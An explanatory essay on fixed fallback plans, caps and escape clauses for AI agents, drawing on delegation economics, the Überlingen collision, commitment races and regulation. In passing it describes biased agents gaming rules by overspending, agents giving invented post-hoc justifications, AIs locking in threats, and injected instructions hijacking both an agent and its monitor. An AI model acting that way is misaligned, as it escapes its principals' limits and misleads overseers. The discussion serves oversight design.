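Caps do well when needs are spread smoothly, but Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives a simple case where they don't. In terms of the capacity agent, suppose the need is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the bias is 0.1. If the principal allows only those two amounts, the agent picks the right one each time. When the need is 0.4, the agent would like 0.5, but it picks 0.4 because that is closer than 0.9. The best cap, at 0.9, lets it rent 0.5 when the need is 0.4, and the principal loses 0.005 on average.

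Fallback plans often form a short list rather than a smooth scale, since an agent may face only a handful of distinct emergencies. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that with a few equally likely situations, the best menu has gaps between its options, and a small increase in the agent's bias usually shifts the options upward without removing any. Their example is a jury that would rather reach some verdict than none. Jurors unsure about murder might compromise on manslaughter, so the judge tells them to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed it. Removing the tempting middle option makes the jury's decision depend more on the evidence. Similarly, a server agent that is reluctant to shut anything down might choose better between carrying on and shutting down if it isn't also offered a half-measure that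 it would always pick.

A limit can also work better when it covers several decisions together. If the agent rents capacity in two regions and wants too much in both by the same amount, it has no reason to favour either region. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that when the bias is large, the principal should fix the total and let the agent decide the split. This is useful even when the bias is so large that the principal would allow no choice if each region were handled separately.

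*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when the principal doesn't know how likely each need is. For biases up to 0.5, no rule without lotteries beats full discretion. The cap at $1-b$ has the same worst-case loss, $b^2$, so a principal that guesses the odds wrongly does no worse by this standard.

Lotteries can improve on this. The best rule always allows a default action, forbids a band of actions just above it, and allows a range above that band only some of the time, with limits that vary at random. At $b = 0.5$ the default is about 0.41, the band runs to about 0.59, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to 0.17. At $b = 0.2$ the loss falls only from 0.040 to 0.039, which would hardly justify the difficulty of explaining a randomized emergency procedure to a regulator.

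### Escape clauses

All these limits can cause large losses in an extreme case. Suppose the capacity agent has a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, and that in one surge out of a hundred the need is 3, far above the usual range. The loss under the cap in that surge is $(3-0.8)^2 = 4.84$. This raises the average loss to 0.077, which is higher than the 0.040 under full discretion.

An escape clause could let the agent ignore the cap, with a penalty of, say, 0.2 for both the agent and the principal, perhaps because each use causes a delay. In an ordinary surge the agent can gain at most 0.16 by ignoring the cap, so it complies. In the extreme surge it gains 5.76, so it uses the clause. The average loss falls to 0.031. Any penalty between 0.16 and 5.76 would lead to the same behavior, but a low one is better because the principal also bears it in the extreme surge.

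If the principal had known that an extreme surge would need exactly 3, it could have added 3 to the allowed amounts and done slightly better than with the escape clause. To use an escape clause, the principal only has to know that leaving the cap is worth much more to the agent in a real emergency than on an ordinary day, which makes escape clauses attractive for situations nobody has imagined.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) applies the idea to a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty if it does. In normal times the penalty deters it, and the banker decides alone. When a large enough shock hits, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government therefore never incurs the penalty, but its power to overrule still changes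 what the banker does. The best penalty is above zero, since otherwise the government would interfere constantly, but low enough that the threat to overrule is credible.

It is hard to say what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. A fine affects the agent's choice only if its objective gives weight to money. A quota might work better. An agent allowed three departures from its fallback plan each month has a reason to save them for serious cases, provided it cares about later incidents as well as the present one.

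### Limits that the principal can't fully enforce

The cap assumes that the agent cannot exceed it. That is reasonable if the principal removes the permission, but a written instruction is closer to a fiscal rule, which a government can break if it accepts the consequences. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that governments keep to their fiscal limits only about half the time. The paper studies a government that overspends and a society that can respond only with a penalty, which hurts both sides and is limited in size.

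Under a condition on how likely large shocks are, the best rule is a single limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. Milder penalties for smaller breaches are wasteful, because they hurt society while deterring less. If the maximum penalty is too weak to enforce the ideal limit, society should set a looser limit. When penalties are weak and large shocks are rare, the best limit is one the government breaks in the worst crises, accepting the penalty each time. Halac and Yared point out that such a rule amounts to an escape clause.

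A company that can only suspend or retrain an agent after it breaks an instruction is in a similar position. If the company's instructions set the same strict limit that it would build into the permissions, it may face frequent breaches and suspensions. The comparison holds only if the prospect of suspension affects what the agent does, and it may not.

Emergencies also tend to cluster. In Halac and Yared (2014), *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, a high need for spending today makes a high need tomorrow more likely. If society resets the rule each period, it should use a debt limit that depends on the current debt and the last shock. By the same reasoning, the capacity agent's cap should be higher the day after a large surge.

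A rule set once and for all can do better by becoming too lax tomorrow if the government spends a lot today. A government whose needs are actually low today will probably have low needs tomorrow, when it would regret the missing discipline, so it has a reason not to overspend now. This works because the government wants to restrain its future self. An AI agent with a permanently wrong objective would welcome a lax rule tomorrow and would overspend today to get it.

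### What bias means for an AI agent

The agent's bias could come from a wrong objective, as when its developers reward uptime and ignore cost. This fits the model fairly well if the agent errs in the same direction each time. But the principal will seldom know the exact size of $b$. He and colleagues show that their rule still does best in the worst case if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single cap for every type of agent is best if the principal's losses rise steeply enough as the action moves away from the ideal. Otherwise the principal should offer a choice of terms and learn something from the agent's pick.

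Overconfidence is a different problem, because the agent may want what the principal wants and still misjudge the need in either direction. Suppose the capacity agent's estimate is 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low the other half, and it treats the estimate as exact. A cap alone doesn't correct the low estimates. Adding a floor of 0.2 to a cap of 0.8 on how much the agent rents reduces the expected loss from 0.032 to 0.029. Laussel and Long (2019) likewise recommend both a floor and a cap for a politician whose preferences voters don't know, and a wider range between them when the state of the world is more uncertain.

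Some rules that suit a trustworthy agent would work badly for an overconfident one. In Kováč and Krähmer (2013), *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, the agent knows how well it can interpret the information it will receive, and chooses among several sets of limits before receiving it. An agent that overrates its ability would probably choose the limits designed for a better agent.

The models also assume that actions lie on a scale, as speed, spending and capacity do. But some actions, such as restarting a database and restoring a backup, have no obvious order. Without a scale, the principal has to decide about each action separately. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) reports that finding the best set of allowed actions is computationally hard in general, although a simple threshold gets within a factor of two of the best result if the agent's bias has the right form.

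The most serious problem for fallback plans is that the principal must be able to list every possible state. Even He and colleagues, whose principal doesn't know the odds, assume it knows that the need lies between 0 and 1. The surge with a need of 3 shows what can happen when that assumption is false. A cap has an advantage over a plan that must name each situation, because it also applies in situations nobody listed. But the principal chose the cap's level by averaging over the situations it did list, and has no reason to think that level suits the others.

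### Who decides when the plan has no entry?

Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, for much the same reasons that fallback plans are. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete in the same way. In one of its examples, a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room finds a vase in its path. Nobody told the robot to avoid vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, since everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things. If the worker and employer disagreed about what the job included, a court could read the missing term into the contract. The paper concludes that AI systems need some way to draw on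 these shared norms, as human workers do.

When a fallback plan doesn't cover a situation, the principal can have the agent take a default action such as stopping, decide for itself, or ask a person. The delegation model gives some guidance on the first two. A fixed action loses the variance of $x$, which measures how widely the right responses vary, while full discretion loses $b^2$. In a situation that nobody planned for, the right response could be almost anything, which favours letting the agent decide. But the agent's errors are probably larger there too, since neither its training nor its testing covered the case. Whether to trust it depends on whether the variance or $b^2$ grows faster, which can't be determined from the model.

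Having an agent ask a person for approval may give that person less control than it seems to. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. An engineer asked to approve an agent's repair to a server has formal authority. But if the engineer can see what is wrong with the server only through the agent's summary, the agent has most of the real authority. The principal can shift some of it back to the engineer by providing readings from a monitor that the agent doesn't control.

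## What changes when others respond to the agent's plan or rely on it?

An attacker who knows the server agent's plan can adapt to it, whereas a full disk cannot. Customers, pilots and other AI agents can also adapt to an agent's plan if they know it. Their reactions can be a reason for or against locking the agent into a plan.

### Winning by losing an option

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling used the game of chicken to explain how losing an option can help. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies Schelling's argument to nuclear threats.

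Suppose the drivers are Ann and Bob, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Without commitment, the game has three equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither driver gains by changing alone. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but nothing in the game determines which driver swerves. In the third, each goes straight with probability $p$. Ann then averages $-p$ if she swerves and $(1-p) - 10p$ if she goes straight. These are equal when $p = 0.1$, so both drivers average −0.1 and they crash in one game out of a hundred on average.

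If Ann throws out her wheel, the top row of the table disappears. Bob now chooses between −1 and −10, so he swerves and Ann gets 1. Having fewer options helps her because Bob's choice depends on what she can do. But if Bob doesn't see her do it, or throws out his own wheel at the same time, they both get −10.

### Committing to a probability

It can be better to commit to how often you will do something than to a single action. Suppose the server agent can run a full security scan each night, which slows the site, and an attacker decides whether to break in. The agent's payoffs come first:

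| | Attacker stays away | Attacker breaks in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent scans | −1, 0 | −2, −4 |
| Agent doesn't scan | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If the agent and the attacker each choose without knowing the other's choice, in equilibrium the agent scans on 20% of nights, the attacker breaks in on one night in nine, and the agent loses an average of 1.11 a night. If the agent commits to scanning every night, the attacker stays away and the agent loses 1 a night. If it instead commits to scanning on a random 21% of nights, a break-in earns the attacker an average of $0.79 \times 1 - 0.21 \times 4 = -0.05$, so the attacker still stays away and the agent loses only 0.21 a night on average.

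This advantage is general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that when the leader in a two-player game commits to probabilities and the follower makes the best reply, the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment. This includes correlated equilibria, where a mediator privately recommends a move to each player. Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), gives a complete analysis for finite games. The result depends on the leader being able to randomise, since a leader who has to announce a single move in rock-paper-scissors always loses.

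Partial commitment carries no such guarantee. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit to a set of actions but still choose freely within it, much like an agent with a menu. If the available sets divide the scale of actions into separate ranges, the leader's result lies between those of no commitment and full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than with no commitment. So a menu that works well against disk faults might work badly against an attacker who can predict what the agent will pick from it.

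### Does anyone see the lock?

Suppose the agent is meant to scan every night, and the attacker checks this in a log that is wrong 1% of the time. If the log shows no scan, an attacker who expects one will assume the log is wrong and stay away. But then the agent could raise its payoff by 1 by skipping the scan, so the attacker has no reason to expect one. Using this kind of reasoning, Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

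Bagwell's result is less damaging than it looks, because van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that it holds only if the players never randomise. If they can randomise and the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation nearly always survives a little noise, although this can fail for special combinations of payoffs. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's in the laboratory, with signals of different quality, and found that experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

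A small chance that outsiders will misread the lock therefore probably matters little in practice. Whether they can check it at all matters much more. A company that removes its agent's permissions without telling anyone may prevent mistakes, but it won't deter outsiders.

### When others plan around the response

Sometimes a fixed response is useful mainly because other people know what it will be. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both go left or both go right, but they have to agree on which. Aircraft on a collision course have a similar problem and much less time to solve it.

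Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues spoken instructions if a collision seems likely. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened second by second.

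The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. At 21:34:49 (UTC) he began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, as they started down, their TCAS announced "climb" and the Boeing's announced "descend". The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and gave the wrong position for the Boeing. He turned to a delayed Airbus on another frequency and did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS told the crew to climb faster. The planes collided eight seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

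The planes would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of instructions. With TCAS, one plane would have climbed and the other descended, and with only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. TCAS could sometimes reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite, but only once the planes were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending together at almost the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

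The rules did not settle which instruction had priority. One document from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, warned pilots never to manoeuvre against TCAS, but another left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also called obeying air traffic control one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* reports that US rules already put TCAS first. It also describes a near-collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001 after a similar conflict of instructions.

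In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and in 2004 it asked for uniform and unambiguous rules. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The investigators agreed in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but thought that in this situation the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. They also recommended a way for TCAS to notify controllers automatically, because the controller in Zurich did not know that the Boeing's fallback plan had started.

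Drones raise the same issue when they lose their radio link and the remote pilot can no longer steer them. Operators of larger drones therefore program a lost-link route before the flight and give it to air traffic control. In the United States, the drone's transponder can also switch to the code 7400, so controllers know the link has failed. They can then move other aircraft out of the way. A drone that worked out a shorter or safer route would make that harder, unless it could tell the controllers in time. A designer who doesn't want to forbid such changes entirely can penalize the agent for changing a plan that others rely on.

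### When people know the trigger

If people can see that a trigger is close, they may act before it is reached and so help to set it off. This may have happened in China at the start of 2016, when the stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

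On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index fell far enough to trigger both halts. After the 15-minute pause, its loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes. On 7 January it triggered both halts again, and trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

An investor who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it starts, especially if they have borrowed money to buy shares and can't risk being stuck with them. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) modelled investors who trade to share risk, and found that a circuit breaker tends to lower prices and make them more volatile. The extra volatility makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) call this the magnet effect. Their model predicts that as the market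 nears the trigger, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely, and they report that market data support these predictions.

The evidence from China points the same way. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. Chinese exchanges also limit how far each share can move in a day, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, and two days of trading can't show how far the market would have fallen without the rule. In the US, by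 contrast, a five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 seems to have helped end a crash.

A hostile person can also set off a known trigger on purpose. If the server agent makes the database read-only whenever 5% of requests fail, a competitor could stop the shop from taking orders by sending enough bad requests. The principal could keep the threshold secret or vary it at random, as with the security scans. That would make the trigger harder to exploit, but also harder for honest users to plan around. A reasonable compromise might be to publish what the agent will do but keep the exact threshold private.

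### Committing too early

In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so both drivers have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AIs could face the same pressure. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. These agents make threats when they expect the threats to work, and they usually give in to credible threats. The agent that commits first can therefore control the other, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully.

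In one example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each lock themselves into punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a request that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. Years later they meet and end up at war. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is serious, but thinks AIs could make such commitments more easily than people can, by changing their own code.

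One possible defence is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose you and another agent are dividing $10, and you think $5 each is fair. If the other agent has locked itself into demanding $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Its expected payoff is then slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for half. But this deters only agents that take your policy into account before committing. In the online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), the agenda's author points out that the other agent may have locked in its demand while expecting you to follow a different policy.

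*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can delay looking. If both agents claim slightly too much, they can also use graduated punishments instead of all-out conflict. In the post's example, two agents that each claim 51% of a pie end up with 47% each. The author later found a possible flaw. An agent might benefit from making an exception for opponents that locked themselves in without knowing about the exception. Rigid opponents would then win, and the race could start again.

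The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes making bargaining failures less harmful. Suppose two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something, and neither can verify the other's lock until it is too late. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they bargain that leaves both better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, each could adopt an escape clause in advance, committing it to look for an outcome both prefer to fighting if their demands clash and the other has adopted the same clause.

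An agent with a renegotiation clause may demand more because it expects conflict to do less harm, and the other side may then refuse to take part. Sauerberg (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, gives efficient methods for finding out whether a suitable improvement exists in some cases, but shows that other cases are computationally hard. Some locks could also rule out these clauses by accident, so a principal that fixes an agent's bargaining position should check that it has left room for renegotiation.

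All of this is theory about AIs more capable than today's, but simple purchasing agents could run into a milder version of the problem. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are each locked into demanding 60% of the gains from a sale, they will never make a deal, even though both companies would prefer an even split to nothing.

### Automated nuclear launch

The most extreme use of a lock as a threat is a machine that launches nuclear weapons automatically. The Soviet Union developed a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would make the final decision. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that former Soviet officials disagree about whether the system ever entered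 service.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom to find out whether full automation would make a threat more convincing. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin gives NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version Putin keeps control of the weapons, and in the other an AI system launches them automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

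In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of the other group.

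This version stated outright that a computer would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the effect. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left that sentence out. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament saw both explicit threats. They put the chance of a strike at about 39% in either case, but were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

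So automating the threat had some effect, but the MPs, whose views matter most for policy, did not find it more believable. The surveys also measured reactions to an imaginary crisis in which intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government might doubt that, and an automated system that nobody believes in carries the same risk of a mistaken launch without deterring anyone. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile strike with its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, a check that a fully automated launch system would not have had.

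## What does a plan fixed in advance add to accountability?

Suppose the overnight server agent responds to an alarm by restoring the previous evening's backup, which erases a day's orders. The shop's customers, its insurer and perhaps a court will ask whether the agent was supposed to do that and who is accountable for it. A fallback plan fixed in advance can make these questions easier to answer in four ways, though a plan may help in some of these ways and not others.

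People can review a plan fixed in advance before it does any harm. An engineer who reads "if 5% of requests fail, restore the last backup" can see that this will lose any orders placed since that backup, and cross it out. An agent's judgement is much harder to review. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, acknowledges that a developer can't guarantee how a model will behave, and that some real situations are hard to anticipate in tests. A company could instead have a person approve each action as it comes up, but the paper warns that someone with many requests to approve must decide each one quickly and may start approving them without proper review. Reviewers of a plan fixed in advance have more time, and can spend a week on it if they need to.

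Investigators can also check whether the agent complied by comparing what it did with what the plan required for that condition. Without a plan, they would have to decide whether restoring the backup was reasonable, already knowing how badly it turned out.

An approved plan also helps to trace responsibility. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each of them can blame the others. A fallback plan for unusually high prices that named its approver would narrow the dispute. Either the plan allowed the purchase, and the approver has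 to explain why, or somebody failed to make the assistant follow it.

Finally, a fixed plan treats similar cases the same way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent built on one might respond to a given fault by restarting the database 90% of the time and restoring the backup the other 10%. If two shops have that fault, there is an 18% chance that the agent restarts one shop's database and restores the other's backup. The second shop would lose orders and want to know why it was treated differently.

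Equal treatment can still be unfair, though. A plan that cuts off the regions with the most failed requests might shut out customers with poor rural connections every time. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that constraints set in advance can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Someone therefore still has to check whom the plan affects.

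### Proving what the plan was without publishing it

If the shop keeps its trigger's exact threshold secret to prevent anyone from setting off the plan on purpose, it can claim after an outage that the threshold was whatever suits its defence.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, offer a solution to this kind of problem. It uses a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of leaving a sealed envelope with a third party. For the server agent, a simple version would work like this:

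1. The shop writes out its plan $\pi$, including the exact threshold, and picks a long random number $r$.
2. It computes $c = H(\pi, r)$. Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.
3. It publishes $c$, or gives it to a regulator who records the date.
4. After an incident, it shows $\pi$ and $r$ to an auditor, who computes the fingerprint again and compares it with $c$.

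If the shop has changed the threshold from 5% to 8% in the meantime, the fingerprints won't match. The random number keeps the plan secret until the audit. Without it, an attacker who knew the rest of the plan could find the threshold by computing the fingerprints for all 191 values from 1% to 20%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and checking which one matched.

The shop may not want to reveal the threshold even after an incident, since it will go on using it. Kroll and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the monitor's reading was $x$ and the agent took action $a$. The shop proves that it knows some $\pi$ and $r$ for which

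$$H(\pi, r) = c \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(x) = a.$$

Customers then know that the agent followed the plan fixed before the incident, without learning the exact threshold. If the shop publishes such a proof for each incident, customers can also check that the agent followed the same plan every time.

Random choices need extra care because an agent that is meant to scan for intruders on a random 21% of nights could skip a scan and put it down to chance. Kroll and colleagues discuss a similar problem in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, where applicants have to trust that nobody picked the winners. A computer can generate its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. If the shop commits to the seed in advance, an auditor can later work out on which nights the agent should have scanned. The shop shouldn't be able to choose the seed by itself, because it could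 try many and keep one it likes.

None of this shows that the plan was good. A dishonest shop could file fingerprints of two plans, one with a threshold of 5% and one with 8%, and later reveal whichever helps it, unless the regulator accepts only one plan per agent at a time. The proof also doesn't verify the monitor's reading, so a shop that controls the monitor could enter a false one.

If nobody foresaw a situation, the plan may have no entry for an auditor to check. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), an online summary published before the article of the same name, suggests that overseers look for invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever its input. For example, the shop might commit to a rule that the agent never deletes customer data during an alarm. An auditor can check this in any incident, including one the plan doesn't mention. If the shop takes away the agent's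 permission to delete data, the auditor can check the permission before any incident.

### What the rules require

Regulators have begun to ask for fallback plans, but they differ in how much of the plan they want fixed in advance. The EU's non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, recommend safeguards that enable a fallback plan in case of problems. For example, the system might switch from a statistical method to a rule-based one, or ask a human operator before it continues.

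The EU AI Act is binding but requires less. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 15, makers can achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a maker could comply with no fallback plan beyond a safe stop. Article 12, by contrast, makes automatic logs compulsory. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these articles from 2 August 2026 to uses on its high-risk list, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would set the latest starting dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

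The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, their benefits and risks, and how the maker will develop, test and release them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds 95% of the strokes in a test chosen in advance. If the retrained version finds only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. These plans deal with updates rather than emergencies, but a regulator could treat changes to a fallback plan the same way. The company could then keep its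 plan up to date without being free to rewrite it after an accident.

China has made the fallback itself subject to inspection. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 cars, whose driver must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their operating conditions. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the maker's safety management, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road.

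The standard specifies what triggers a "minimal risk strategy" and how the car must carry it out. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told the news agency Xinhua that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside where it doesn't obstruct traffic, while a Level 4 car should aim for a safe area out of the way of traffic, which is stricter (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*).

经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) shows that drafting began in 2025, before the robotaxi outage in Wuhan. By February 2026, a draft required Level 3 cars to move out of the way and stop if the driver didn't respond, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

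The final text also covers remote assistance, the news site TechNode reports. The June draft required a Level 4 system to manage risks by itself, without relying on remote assistance for the driving, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Under that wording, a maker could not depend on the kind of remote driving that Tesla keeps as a last resort. A car that meets the requirement should still be able to stop safely when it loses its data link, because nobody was driving it remotely.

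Local rules can set in advance what people must do after a driverless car has stopped. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, summarises Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the operator must send someone to it within 15 minutes. The operator must also have one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, but can get approval for each officer to cover up to three vehicles. An inspector can check whether an operator met these requirements far more easily than whether it kept a promise to respond promptly.

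### Could complete logs replace the lock?

A critic might say that accountability requires good records rather than locking the agent into a plan. The agent could respond as it saw fit, as long as it recorded every reading, action and reason. Investigators would then know far more about the incident than they could learn from a two-line plan. Courts hold surgeons accountable in much this way. No script covers every operation, so a court looks at the records and asks what a competent surgeon would have done.

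But the court can also question the surgeon and compare the surgeon with others. An AI agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence. Shavit and colleagues see the reasoning that language models write out as a convenient record of how the models reached a decision, but they cite experiments in which models did not rely on it. An agent asked to explain itself afterwards is likely to invent a justification. The written reasoning may also run to thousands of words per action, more than a person can keep up with. A second AI system could read it all, but a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the second system too.

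Records of what the agent did are more reliable than records of its reasons, provided the agent can't edit them. Investigators still need these records when the agent is locked into a plan, so that they can compare its actions with the plan. But people read them only after the harm, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people can only review afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. By this standard, the server agent might restart the database on its own judgement and leave a record, but restoring the backup should need approval or a plan that allows it.

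The critic could also propose a compromise, in which the agent has a written plan but may depart from it if it records why and alerts a person. This keeps many of the gains:

| | Locked plan | Written plan the agent may leave | Logs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review before harm | People review what the agent will do | People review what it will probably do | People review how it did in tests |
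| Check afterwards | Compare the action with the plan | Compare, then judge the reason for any departure | Judge the whole response |
| Who is responsible | Whoever approved the plan | Whoever approved the plan or allowed departures | Whoever gave the agent its access |
| Like cases alike | In every case the plan covers | Unless the agent departs in one of them | Only if the agent is consistent |

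How much the lock adds to the compromise depends on when the agent would depart from the plan. If it departs in 2% of incidents, reviewers know what it will do in the other 98%. But it will mostly depart in unusual incidents, which may include the most damaging ones. The plan is also most likely to be wrong in unusual incidents, so a principal who adds the lock for accountability may get a worse response to them.

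### When following the plan becomes an excuse

A plan meant to hold people accountable can also discourage them from thinking, because they can defend a bad outcome by saying that they followed the procedure. For example, an engineer who can see that a server's disk is merely full might still leave the server shut down until morning because that is the plan, and the shop would lose a night's sales.

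Shavit and colleagues want developers, deployers and users to agree on baseline practices, so that after an accident investigators can find out who departed from them. If everyone followed the practices and the harm happened anyway, this method identifies no one to hold accountable. Their white paper also includes the principle that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm from an agent, which would close that gap. Under that principle, investigators who found that the agent had followed the plan would still have to examine the conduct of the people who approved the plan, and of anyone who had an override and didn't use it.

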